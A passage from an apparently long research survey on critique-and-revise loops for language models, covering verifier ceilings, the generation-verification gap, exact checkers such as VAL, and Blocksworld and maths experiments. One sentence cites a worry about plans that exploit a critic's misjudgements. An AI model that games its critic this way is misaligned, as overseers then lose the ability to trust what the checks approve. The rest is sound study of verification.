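A model may misread the theory in the same way when it drafts and when it critiques. In the coffee example, suppose the model takes the loss of 15 sacks to mean 15 per cent. It solves $100 - 2P = 0.85\,(10 + P)$ and predicts a price of about 32.1 instead of 35. As critic it repeats the calculation, so it approves 32.1 and would reject a correct draft of 35. For this problem $s = 0$, so the loop can only stop on a wrong answer. If this happens on one problem in ten, the ceiling of 0.83 falls to about 0.75 overall.

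A model that checks its own work tends to miss its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), each judge saw wrong answers to questions about medical images from six models, without knowing which model had written them. Judges were more likely to approve wrong answers they had written themselves, even after allowing for lenient judges and for errors that fool everyone. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, checking solutions to difficult maths problems, was worst at catching errors in its own solutions. Using a different model as the critic reduces this problem but may not remove it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that the more alike two models' solutions are, the more often one accepts the other's wrong answers.

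A better generator may raise the ceiling less than expected, because its remaining errors are harder to see. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make fewer surface errors, such as self-contradictions, that make a wrong answer easy to reject. If $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and $f$ stays at 0.2, the ceiling rises from 0.83 to 0.95. If $f$ also rises, from 0.2 to 0.5, the ceiling only reaches 0.89.

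Real loops also revise a rejected draft instead of starting again, and the critique shows the editor what the critic checks for. Suppose that 50 of 100 first drafts are valid, 10 have a fault that the critic can't detect, and 40 have one that it can. The critic approves the first 60 and sends back the other 40. If revision repairs a detectable fault three times as often as it turns it into an undetectable one, 30 of the 40 will end up valid and 10 will not, so 80% of the final drafts will be valid. If the two outcomes are equally common, 70% will be. Replacing each rejected draft with fresh ones until the critic approves one would give 83%, because a fresh draft is five times as likely to be valid as to have an undetectable fault. In this example, revision beats starting again only if the editor repairs faults more than five times as often as it makes them undetectable. Byrnes's worry about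 plans that exploit a critic's misjudgements can be understood as a worry about this ratio.

### Drawing on what the model already knows

If the critic is the same model as the generator, it is not obvious how the loop can improve anything. The usual answer is that recognising a good text is easier than writing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a measurable quantity, the generation-verification gap. Let $J(G)$ be the average score of the texts that generator $G$ writes. Let a verifier $V$ judge these texts, and let $G_V$ be the same collection of texts after giving more weight to the ones that $V$ rates highly, or discarding those it rejects. The gap is

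$$\text{gap}(G, V) = J(G_V) - J(G).$$

For a single problem and a critic that only approves or rejects, this is the ceiling minus $p$, which is $0.83 - 0.50 = 0.33$ in the running example. The difference is positive whenever the critic approves valid drafts more often than invalid ones and the generator produces some of each.

Song and colleagues measured the gap by having the same model generate and check answers. On trivia questions it was less than one percentage point for models of every size, including one that answered 41% correctly. A model that has never learned a fact can't recognise it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, most models still had no gap. Only the largest could use their own judgements, and they gained a lot. One solved 9% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers added 17 percentage points. When the team repeatedly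 trained models on answers the models themselves had approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. These were 2024 models without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date. But the reason improvement levels off applies more generally, since no new information enters from one round to the next.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found something similar without any training: answers contained almost no new information after the first revision. It also separated noticing an error from knowing how to correct it, by telling models which of their multiple-choice answers were wrong. This helped all five models, by 1.1 to 7.4 points, but they varied in how often they then chose the right answer. With four choices, a model that avoids its old answer and guesses will be right a third of the time, so a repair rate of 0.33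 on such a test may be due to guessing alone.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give an account of what self-improvement can draw on. A model can't create information about the world by rereading its own output. But it may hold "hidden knowledge" that it fails to use when it writes. They call the process of bringing this out sharpening. Let $r(y \mid x)$ be the model's own rating of response $y$ to prompt $x$. A sharpened model gives, at least approximately, the response with the highest rating:

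$$\hat{y}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\; r(y \mid x).$$

The simplest rating Huang and colleagues use is the probability that the model assigns to the whole response. Because a model writes one token at a time, it can miss the complete answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose it gives a 60% chance to starting with "First", split evenly among ten continuations, so that each complete answer has a probability of 6%. It gives the other 40% to starting with "Since", and 90% of that goes to a single continuation, so that answer has a probability of 36%. A model that always picks the most likely next token starts with "First" and misses the 36% answer. Finding the most probable answer can take an enormous search, but rating a given answer is quick. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest probability, which often beat picking the most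 likely token each time.

Sharpening helps only if the model sometimes writes a good answer and its ratings favour good answers. If one draft in a thousand conforms to the theory, a batch of 50 will contain a conforming plan only about 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues show that training with deliberate exploration can sometimes get around this first requirement. The second fails when the model is confident in a misreading of the theory, and sharpening then makes it produce that misreading more reliably.

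Putting a theory in the context gives the model new information. The trivia result applies to a model that relies on memory, whereas a model given the theory can look facts up in it. But the loop can use only as much of the theory as the model understands, and rereading the theory adds no further information.

### What an exact checker guarantees

A checker is sound if everything it approves conforms to the theory, and complete if it approves everything that conforms. In the notation above, soundness means $f = 0$ and completeness means $s = 1$. With a sound checker, the ceiling is $ps/ps = 1$, so any draft the loop stops on is valid. If a sound checker is incomplete, the loop only takes longer. The average number of drafts is $1/(ps)$, so it doubles if the checker approves only half of the valid ones. This is why Stroebl and colleagues worry much more about false acceptances than about false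 rejections, although a checker that rejected every valid draft would be useless.

Exact checking also improves a loop that revises. If the loop stops as soon as a draft is correct, the keep rate is 1 and the recurrence becomes

$$Acc_t = 1 - (1 - CS)^t\,(1 - Acc_0).$$

With a perfect checker, a repair rate of 0.30 and a starting accuracy of 0.50, accuracy reaches 0.92 after five rounds and 0.99 after ten. Yang and colleagues confirmed this pattern by giving models perfect verdicts on their answers. Without a checker, the limit stays below 1 as long as revision sometimes breaks a correct answer. But it may still be well above the starting accuracy, and it depends on two rates that better models and prompts can raise. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction".

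Even with a sound checker, a loop may never finish if the model can't solve the problem. The guarantee also covers only what is in the text. Yin (2026) emphasises in *Grading the Graders* that checking each proposed answer can't show that none is missing. Substituting $x = 2$ into $x^2 = 4$ confirms that 2 is a solution but doesn't reveal $-2$. Likewise, a coffee forecast that mentions only the new price conforms to the two equations, though they also imply that sales fall from 40 sacks to 30. A loop that handles every objection by deleting something could end with a blank page, since a blank page contains no unjustified claims.

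Most users ask questions and want answers in ordinary language. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) divides the work into three steps. A language model translates the question into a formula, a program called a solver decides the formula and supplies a certificate, and the model reports the result in words. Another program can check the certificate, but it covers only the solver's step, not the translation or the report.

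Translation is the harder of the two unprotected steps. Suppose someone writes the Blocksworld rules for a checker and forgets to say that the hand must be empty before it picks up a block. The checker will approve plans in which the hand holds two blocks at once, because its rules allow them. Huang and Deng cite a test in which a strong model translated only 38 of 150 statements perfectly.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked six models to write formal descriptions of what 164 small programs should do. A description had to accept the right outputs and reject wrong ones. One program sorts every third item in a list and leaves the others where they are. A description that omitted the second condition would accept every correct program, but also programs that scramble the other items. Scores ranged from 1% for DeepSeek-V3.1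 to 28% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the late-2025 models they tried. These scores understate the models' ability to write descriptions, because a description passed only if a model could also prove that it accepted each right output. Gemini could prove this for only 30% of the descriptions written by human experts.

Reporting errors are rarer. Solvers often look for a counterexample, and then "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds, but a model can report the opposite. When the context contained nothing designed to mislead them, four of the five small models that Huang and Deng tested always reported the result correctly, and the fifth reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. A simple remedy is to have an ordinary program print the conclusion. Translation errors have no such remedy, because only the person who asked the question knows what they meant by it.

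A second language model can compare the formula with the original question, but Yin argues that this check, though external, is not independent, because both models tend to make the same kinds of error. The same objection applies to Leventov's plan for powerful models to help write the textbooks.

### Several theories at once

If every theory has a sound checker and the loop stops only when all the checkers approve the same text, that text conforms to all the theories. But small error rates add up. If a final plan has a 2% chance of violating each of ten theories, as many as 20% of final plans could violate at least one.

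Getting the loop to stop is a separate difficulty, even when the critics make no mistakes and the theories are consistent. Suppose a clinic has two nurses. Its safety manual requires at least one to be on duty at night, and its manual on working hours requires at least one to be off, so that someone is rested in the morning. The first draft of the rota has nobody on duty.

1. The safety critic objects, and the editor puts both nurses on duty.
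2. The working-hours critic objects, and the editor sends both home.
3. The next pass starts from the first draft again.

Each objection is right, and each revision satisfies the rule that prompted it. A rota with one nurse on duty would satisfy both rules, but the editor never tries it. Since every pass produces a change, Leventov's proposed procedure would never return a plan.

Discarding weak critiques breaks the cycle. If the filter becomes stricter with every pass until it discards everything, the loop must stop, but the result depends on which objection the filter discards first. The loop stops with both nurses on duty if that is the objection about working hours, and with nobody on duty if it is the one about safety. A limit on the number of rounds has the same weakness. Both methods guarantee that the loop ends by changing what counts as an objection, without improving the rota.

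*CyberCorrect* (2026) treats self-correction as a control problem, like keeping a room at a steady temperature. It proposes measuring how often a loop oscillates and stopping it when the output is stable. Measuring oscillation would reveal the cycle in the nurses' rota. But stability alone is a poor sign of success, because the rota also becomes stable when the filter blocks one critic's feedback.

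A better rule is to accept a revision only if it reduces the total number of violations across all the theories. With exact checkers, the loop then has to stop, because the total is a whole number that can't fall below zero. Going from no nurses to two replaces one violation with another, so the loop rejects that change and the editor has to propose something else. The editor may never propose the one-nurse rota, in which case the loop ends without a solution, but the checkers will still show which rule the last draft breaks. An editor given both manuals at once is more likely to find the solution. If the theories contradict each other, no plan satisfies them all, so if every critic approves a plan, at least one of them is wrong.

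## Planning experiments with an exact checker

Planning puzzles give the cleanest measurements of a critique-and-revise loop, because the theory is completely written down and a program can check every plan. In most of these experiments the program is VAL, the checker from the Blocksworld example. It steps through the plan from the starting state, checks each action's preconditions before that action, and checks the goal at the end. Researchers can also compare the critic's verdicts with VAL's to count the critic's mistakes separately from the generator's.

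*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* gives further reasons for using formal puzzles. Researchers can generate as many new problems as they like, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. Each puzzle also has too many possible answers for a model to succeed just by avoiding the ones already rejected, as it can on a multiple-choice test.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

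Self-critique did badly in its first careful test. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems, with the rules in English. One prompt asked for a plan, and a second asked the same model to judge the plan and explain any faults in any form. The loop ran until the critic approved the plan or 15 rounds had passed. GPT-4 solved 40 problems in a single attempt, 55 with its own critiques, and 88 with VAL as the critic. The researchers noted that even the rise from 40 to 55 may be partly due to the extra attempts that any loop allows.

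The critic approved 92 of the 100 final plans, including 38 of the 45 that were invalid. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore reported a false-acceptance rate of 84%. That figure exaggerates how often GPT-4 missed the fault in any one invalid plan. The loop stops at the first approval, so an invalid plan that the critic rejects is usually replaced, and the invalid plans left at the end are mostly ones it approved.

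Stechly and colleagues, who extended the same line of experiments, also had GPT-4 judge 500 Blocksworld plans. It accepted 64 of the 345 invalid plans (19%) and 131 of the 155 valid ones, so about a third of the plans it approved were invalid. They report an overall accuracy of 359 out of 500, but their error counts imply 412.

They also ran the loop on three other tasks. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names for everything. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved. In the last three columns, an exact checker decides when to stop, and the columns differ in the feedback the model gets after a failure.

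| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | Told nothing, up to 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-critique lowered accuracy on every task except Blocksworld. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, the main cause was false rejection. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 valid Mystery plans. If a loop has a sound checker and no deadline, false rejections only delay the answer. This loop stopped after 15 rounds and returned its current draft, so it discarded correct answers and ended with worse ones.

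The written criticism was also unreliable. GPT-4 cited connections that were not in the network and misreported whether an action's preconditions held. For correct expressions in the Game of 24, it calculated a value of 24 in 81.6% of cases but approved only 79.1%, so it sometimes calculated the value correctly and still rejected the expression.

Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the feedback hardly matters as long as the verdict is sound. Their figures support this on three of the four tasks. In Blocksworld, though, naming the first illegal move raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, a large difference even with 100 problems. Listing every error gave 83%. The 2023 experiments had found a smaller gap on 50 problems, 74% against 86%. Fresh attempts without feedback reached 68%, and 72% with a limit of 25 attempts. So more than half of the gain in Blocksworld came from trying again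 with a reliable checker, but explaining the error also helped.

### A critic that checks every action

Bohnet and colleagues published a much better result in December 2025, though with models from October 2024. Most of their experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave the generator 16 solved problems before it planned, and had the critic go through the plan action by action.

On 600 problems with three to five blocks, 49.8% of first drafts were valid. One critique per round raised this to 85.5%, and a majority vote of five critiques raised it to 89.3%. With VAL as the critic, the loop reached 91.5%. Gemini's own critiques therefore produced nearly all the improvement that VAL's perfect verdicts did.

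The critic prompt behind these figures contained eight worked examples. The team wrote one by hand, had the model produce the others, and kept only examples whose verdicts agreed with a PDDL validator. The loop was meant to work without an exact checker, but the team used one to choose these examples. This made little difference, because a critic with no worked examples did almost as well on larger Blocksworld problems (79.5% against 79.7%).

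That simpler critic, without voting, produced the results below. Logistics tasks involve delivering packages by truck and plane, and Mini-Grid tasks involve steering a robot through rooms with locked doors and keys. The last column is the gain from self-critique divided by the gain from VAL.

| Problems | First draft | Self-critique | Exact checker | Share of the checker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
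| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |

In hard Logistics, most of the remaining failures came from the generator, which couldn't find a valid plan in ten rounds of revision even with perfect verdicts. In the larger Blocksworld problems, the critic was weaker than the generator and lowered the loop's score by 13 points. It usually erred by accepting invalid plans, and these errors accumulated over the rounds, while false rejections stayed very rare. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern in Mystery Blocksworld. Mini-Grid's descriptions were also so long that the growing prompt sometimes hit the length limit and ended the loop early.

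Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved on the problems with three to five blocks, from 68.0% to 89.5%, as did GPT-4o, from 42.8% to 64.2%. The much smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld but improved a little on Logistics.

The team also tried nine domains from another collection, with 21 problems each and only one solved example for the generator. Accuracy rose sharply in some domains, such as from 4.7% to 91.4% on scheduling satellite observations, but on planning for planetary rovers it rose only from zero to 7.6%. Because the generator started with only one example, it may have learned from the critiques what more examples would otherwise have taught it.

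### What the critic's instructions contribute

Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the critic's prompt one after another, testing on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks. The full prompt, which has no worked examples, contains the PDDL rules, numbered instructions for checking an action, and an order to verify every action. First drafts were valid about 56% of the time throughout.

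| Critic's prompt | Final accuracy | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Without the rules | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Without the numbered instructions either | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Without "verify each action" either | 57.5% | 3.4 |

In the last version, the critic only has to reason through the plan and give a verdict. This improves on the first draft by about one point.

The number of calls helps to explain why. Each problem takes at least two calls, one for the plan and one for the critique. With the weakest prompt, 1,000 problems took about 3,400 calls, which leaves about 1,400 for further rounds. A problem that used every round would have taken about 20 of these, so at most about 75 problems can have ended without the critic's approval. But 425 of the final plans were wrong, so the critic must have stopped the loop early by approving at least about 350 plans that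 broke the rules.

Removing the rules from the critic's prompt lowered the score by five points, and also removing the instructions for applying them lowered it by another 17. Blocksworld is a standard textbook example, so Gemini had very probably learned its rules in training and could check a plan from memory. A critic could not do this with an unfamiliar theory, so these results don't show that stating the theory matters less than explaining how to apply it.

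Because of the order of the removals, there is also no version of the prompt that keeps the rules but drops the procedure, which is the combination closest to Leventov's proposal. The experiment does show that a capable model may not work through a plan step by step unless the prompt makes it. An ethics textbook has no list of preconditions, so someone would first have to decide what the critic should check at each step.

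More critiques per round improved accuracy further. With the eight worked examples, five votes raised it from 79.7% to 84.6%, and two votes raised it to 84.5%. The loop treated a tie as a rejection, so with two votes, both had to be approvals. Requiring agreement makes sense when a critic accepts too many bad plans and rarely rejects a good one.

### The same puzzle in disguise

Mystery Blocksworld tests whether a model is following the rules it is given or relying on prior knowledge of blocks and tables. In the version used by Bohnet and colleagues, "pick up" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast". A clear block has "province", an empty hand is "harmony", and a block that sits on another "craves" it. The model can feast b1 from b4 only if b1 craves b4, b1 has province, and there is harmony. Every Blocksworld plan has an exact counterpart in Mystery Blocksworld, and the renaming doesn't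 affect a conventional planning program.

It makes a great difference to a language model. Gemini's first drafts were valid 22.3% of the time. Self-critique raised this to 35.2%, or 37.8% with five votes, while feedback from VAL gave 37.3%. The half-point difference between the last two is well within the margin of error. Better criticism of the same kind could not have helped much here, because even perfect verdicts left more than 60% of the problems unsolved.

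In one printed run, the critic correctly rejects the tenth step of a plan because "province b1" is false, which means that b1 has another block on top of it. Looking up a condition and comparing it with the current state doesn't require understanding what "province" means. Finding a plan is harder because the model has to work out which moves will make the right conditions true later, and familiar words evidently help it do that. For a theory written in unfamiliar terms, the editor may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the critic.

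### Rules in prose, and agents that act

The most recent negative result, from October 2026, is *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026). It used 50 tasks in five domains, including Blocksworld, assigning internet traffic to servers and finding beds for hospital patients. The language models read the rules in ordinary English, and VAL checked every plan and every action against the task's PDDL model, which the language models never saw. Four language models, all from 2024 or early 2025, attempted the tasks with six prompting methods and three agent designs, for a total of 1,800 runs.

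In 1,200 of these runs, the model had to submit a complete plan. The best combination, GPT-4o with a request to reason before answering, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks. In the other 600, the model acted one move at a time. It could ask to see the current state at any time, but one illegal move ended the run. The best result in this setting was 40%. An agent could always have written a whole plan first and then carried it out, so the environment does not explain the lower score. The agents checked the current state before only 7% of their actions.

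Three of the methods used a form of self-criticism. Self-Refine revised complete plans, so its baseline is the direct prompt. Reflexion and the critic agent were added to ReAct, a standard design in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The figures are percentages of the 40 solvable tasks.

| Model | Direct prompt | Self-Refine | ReAct | Reflexion | Critic agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
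| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 57.5 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 |

No method differed from its baseline by a statistically reliable amount. With 40 tasks, a method needed to gain or lose more than 20 points to pass the researchers' test. Still, no method showed gains like those Bohnet and colleagues reported, and Self-Refine used about five times as many tokens as the direct prompt.

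However, the labels Self-Refine and Reflexion can be misleading, because neither method, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran it, tests criticism against a theory. Because of earlier evidence against self-critique, they allowed the critic in Self-Refine to report only mechanical faults such as unknown names, missing arguments and bad formatting, not illegal moves. Their version of Reflexion wrote a lesson only after a badly formed command, whereas the original method learns from failed attempts.

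In the critic agent, a second call to the same model reviewed each proposed move and could reject it with a reason. About two thirds of the agent's runs on solvable tasks still ended with an illegal move, almost the same share as for plain ReAct. The critic had to approve each move before the agent could make it, so in every one of these runs it had wrongly accepted an illegal move. Its rejections also used up the agent's limited number of turns, so 15% of runs ran out of turns, compared with 0.6% for ReAct.

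Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution. One asked for a tower of blocks that closes into a circle, and another took away the only truck in the destination city. The models identified these tasks as unsolvable in 32 of 360 runs (8.9%), and over half of the successes with complete plans came from a single task. They labelled a solvable task impossible in only one of 1,440 runs. The critic agent identified none of the unsolvable tasks. A critic that examines one move at a time does not check whether any sequence of moves could work, so anyone who wants a loop to report failure has to ask for that separately.

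### Exact criticism and a trained editor

In *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (November 2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained one version of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write plans and another to repair them using exact criticism. Over three rounds of repair, accuracy on 480 problems rose from 81.67% to 85.21%, 88.33% and then 90.83%.

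VAL finds the failure and an ordinary program works out its cause, so this is not self-critique. There are three possible causes: nothing in the plan makes a required condition true, an action makes it true too late, or another action undoes it before it is needed. The earlier Blocksworld example, where the plan tries to pick up b2 with b3 on top of it, is the third kind. The language model receives this diagnosis and proposes a local change, such as moving or replacing one action.

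The results closely fit the formula for a loop with a perfect checker and a steady repair rate. The first drafts left 88 problems unsolved. The three rounds repaired 17, 15 and 12 of them, or 19%, 21% and 21% of those still unsolved before each round.

Local repair also ended up working better than rewriting the whole plan. Liu and colleagues trained other versions of the editor that received comparable feedback but produced a whole new plan. These versions gained more in the first round but then levelled off, for a total gain of 6.7 points, or 7.3 if the model also rewrote its reasoning, compared with 9.2 for local repair.

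For comparison, ordinary self-refinement on the untrained model solved 34.8% of the problems, against 32.9% for a single attempt with reasoning and 45.8% for the most common answer from three attempts. Self-critique by a small model is apparently still a poor substitute for the exact checker, and even for voting among several answers.

### Removing a step the plan needs

Criticism can also damage a good plan. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested revision on everyday tasks in which a model has to choose among software tools. In one example, the critic recommends making a plan more efficient, and the revision drops a required step.

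The approved plan from the Blocksworld example could go wrong in the same way. A critic that checks for efficiency could flag its last two moves, which lift b1 off b4 and put it back. If the editor deletes both, the plan is still valid, but if it deletes only the second, the hand ends up holding b1 and the plan misses its goal. The rules don't require a short plan, so the objection had no basis in the theory.

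Sun and colleagues found that self-revision usually helped when the model had to write a whole plan and often hurt when it only had to choose the next step or steps. For Qwen3-VL-235B, revision raised the share of correct whole plans from 29.3% to 35.3% but lowered the share of correct next steps from 78.0% to 67.3%. They suggest that short decisions leave less for reflection to improve. The starting accuracies probably matter too. Revision raises accuracy only if it fixes more answers than it breaks. For a model that is right 78% of the time, the share of wrong answers it fixes must therefore be more than 3.5 times the share of right answers it breaks. At 29.3%, a ratio of about 0.4 is enough.

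Self-revision worked much better when the model was given a list of common planning errors. With the list, accuracy rose from 29.3% to 58.0% on whole plans and fell only to 74.0% on next steps. As in the Blocksworld ablation, the critic did better when the prompt specified what to look for.

In a further experiment, Gemini 3 Pro criticised GPT-4o's plans for tasks in a simulated environment. These tasks have no PDDL rules, so a language model judged the plans, and its scores deserve some caution. The share of plans that the judge considered correct rose from 35.0% to 65.5%. When GPT-4o carried out the plans, its average reward rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. Good plans can still fail in execution, but a gap this large between the two gains is hard to interpret without an exact checker.

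### Why the results differ

The choice of model explains part of the disagreement, since Gemma gained nothing from a loop that worked well for Gemini and Claude. But it can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o gained 21 points in the experiments of Bohnet and colleagues and nothing in those of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues.

The prompts and the form of the rules explain much of the rest. Bohnet and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on problems with three to five blocks, using the prompt templates from the GPT-4 studies and one solved example. They gave it the material in English and in PDDL. Some prompts asked only for an answer in a fixed format, and others also asked for reasoning.

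| Rules and problems in | Prompt | First draft | After self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Fixed format | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| English | Reasoning and fixed format | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| PDDL | Fixed format | 40.3% | 47.3% |
| PDDL | Reasoning and fixed format | 39.2% | 65.0% |

The same model can therefore gain less than one point or nearly 26 from self-critique on the same kind of problem. Using English and a bare format is enough to reproduce the poor early results. Formal rules help the generator as well as the critic, and the two effects are hard to separate in these figures because a generator that revises better also gains more from each critique.

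*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found a related difference between PDDL and prose plans for using websites. After the models had explored a site and planned again, 84.6% of the material in their PDDL plans matched the reference plans, compared with 65.0% for prose plans. In both formats, fewer plans matched perfectly than before, but the agents completed more of their subgoals. Agreement with a human's plan is a different standard from conformity to rules, and a revision can move away from the human's plan while becoming more useful.

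The source of the feedback and the consequences of a mistake also varied. Liu and colleagues used an exact program as the critic, while the critic in Self-Refine, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran it, couldn't report the most common kind of fault. In their agent experiments, one false acceptance ended the run, whereas loops that revise whole plans can recover from a bad draft if the critic notices it.

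How much revision can achieve depends on the domain. On Hard Logistics and Mystery Blocksworld, the generator fails whatever the critic does. Results vary just as widely on other tasks, such as logic puzzles in which every condition must hold at once.

Separating these causes would require testing one current model on the same problems in both forms, with both a loose and a step-by-step critic. The balance between the faults a critic finds and the good plans it spoils may well have shifted since 2024, because some large models now get most plans right in the first draft. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, large general models such as Kimi-K2.5 solved up to 89% of the problems with no special training and no loop, although a third of those problems needed plans of more than 80 actions.

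## Comparisons across tasks and models

Outside planning, the early evidence for self-critique came largely from maths and general-knowledge tests. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reran some of these tests and traced part of the reported gains to the stopping rule. The original experiments compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop once they matched, so the model revised only wrong answers and could never change a right one. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, the gains disappeared.

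| Model and test | First answer | Loop stops at the correct answer | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The common-sense questions have five options each. A program that picked a new option at random after every wrong answer would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds, so the 89.7% in the table is very weak evidence of self-critique.

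One of the Self-Refine tasks, writing a text using 20 to 30 given words, had a different problem. The first prompt did not make clear that the text needed all of the words, but the feedback prompt included an instruction to look for missing ones. With these prompts, revision raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the first prompt, the first draft used 81.8% of the words, and revision lowered the share to 75.1%.

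Tests of whether self-critique brings outputs into line with a theory could easily repeat this mistake by showing the textbook only to the critic. A better second draft may then be due only to the textbook, so a fair test gives it to the generator too. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set aside unfair comparisons of this kind and found no major study up to May 2024 in which prompting alone made self-correction work on general tasks. It attributed the difficulty to the criticism, because models revised well when the feedback was reliable.

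They allowed exceptions for answers that split into parts the model can check separately, such as a list of politicians born in New York, and for answers that are easy to check as a whole, as in the Game of 24. But a particular model may still check answers badly when the task is easy to check in principle. In the experiments by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 did slightly worse at the Game of 24 after criticising its own answers.

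### Tasks with checkable answers

Newer models do better on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models one chance to revise their answers without outside feedback. They chose tasks where revision seemed likely to help.

In a satisfiability problem, the model sets variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_2$ is false". Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one takes only a single pass down the list. BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) is a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning puzzle, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many fields. The remaining tasks are word games. Each cell shows the score before and after revision. Scores are percentages except in Wordle, which is scored from 0 to 1, and Codenames, where the score is the number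 of correct picks minus wrong ones.

| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
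| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Wordle | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.42 → 0.44 |
| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7 | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

Scores rose in 31 of the 35 comparisons, and 19 of those increases were statistically reliable. Satisfiability showed the largest and steadiest gains. Stav and colleagues report that an average of 65.66% of errors were removed on this task, though the accuracies they print give 68.5%.

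Revision also did the least damage on satisfiability, where it turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of problems, compared with up to 13.25% on BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam. The gap is wider when measured as a share of initially correct answers instead of all problems. Mistral's revisions made 6% of its correct satisfiability solutions wrong, and the other models' revisions less than 1%. Haiku's revisions made 38% of its correct multiple-choice answers wrong on BBEH and 77% on Humanity's Last Exam. A correct satisfiability solution meets every listed condition, so a critic that checks each one has no error to find.

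Haiku's score on 200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam still rose, because it changed 22 wrong answers to right ones and 17 right answers to wrong ones. It answered only five questions correctly both times. This looks more like answering the questions again than finding errors. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* reports a similar result for multiple-choice maths, where revision was statistically indistinguishable from a fresh attempt for four of five models.

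The prompts may explain part of the contrast between tasks. The satisfiability critic had instructions to check each condition in turn, while the critics for the other two benchmarks had only general instructions to look for factual and logical errors. In Blocksworld, step-by-step instructions made a large difference by themselves. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote among several fresh attempts.

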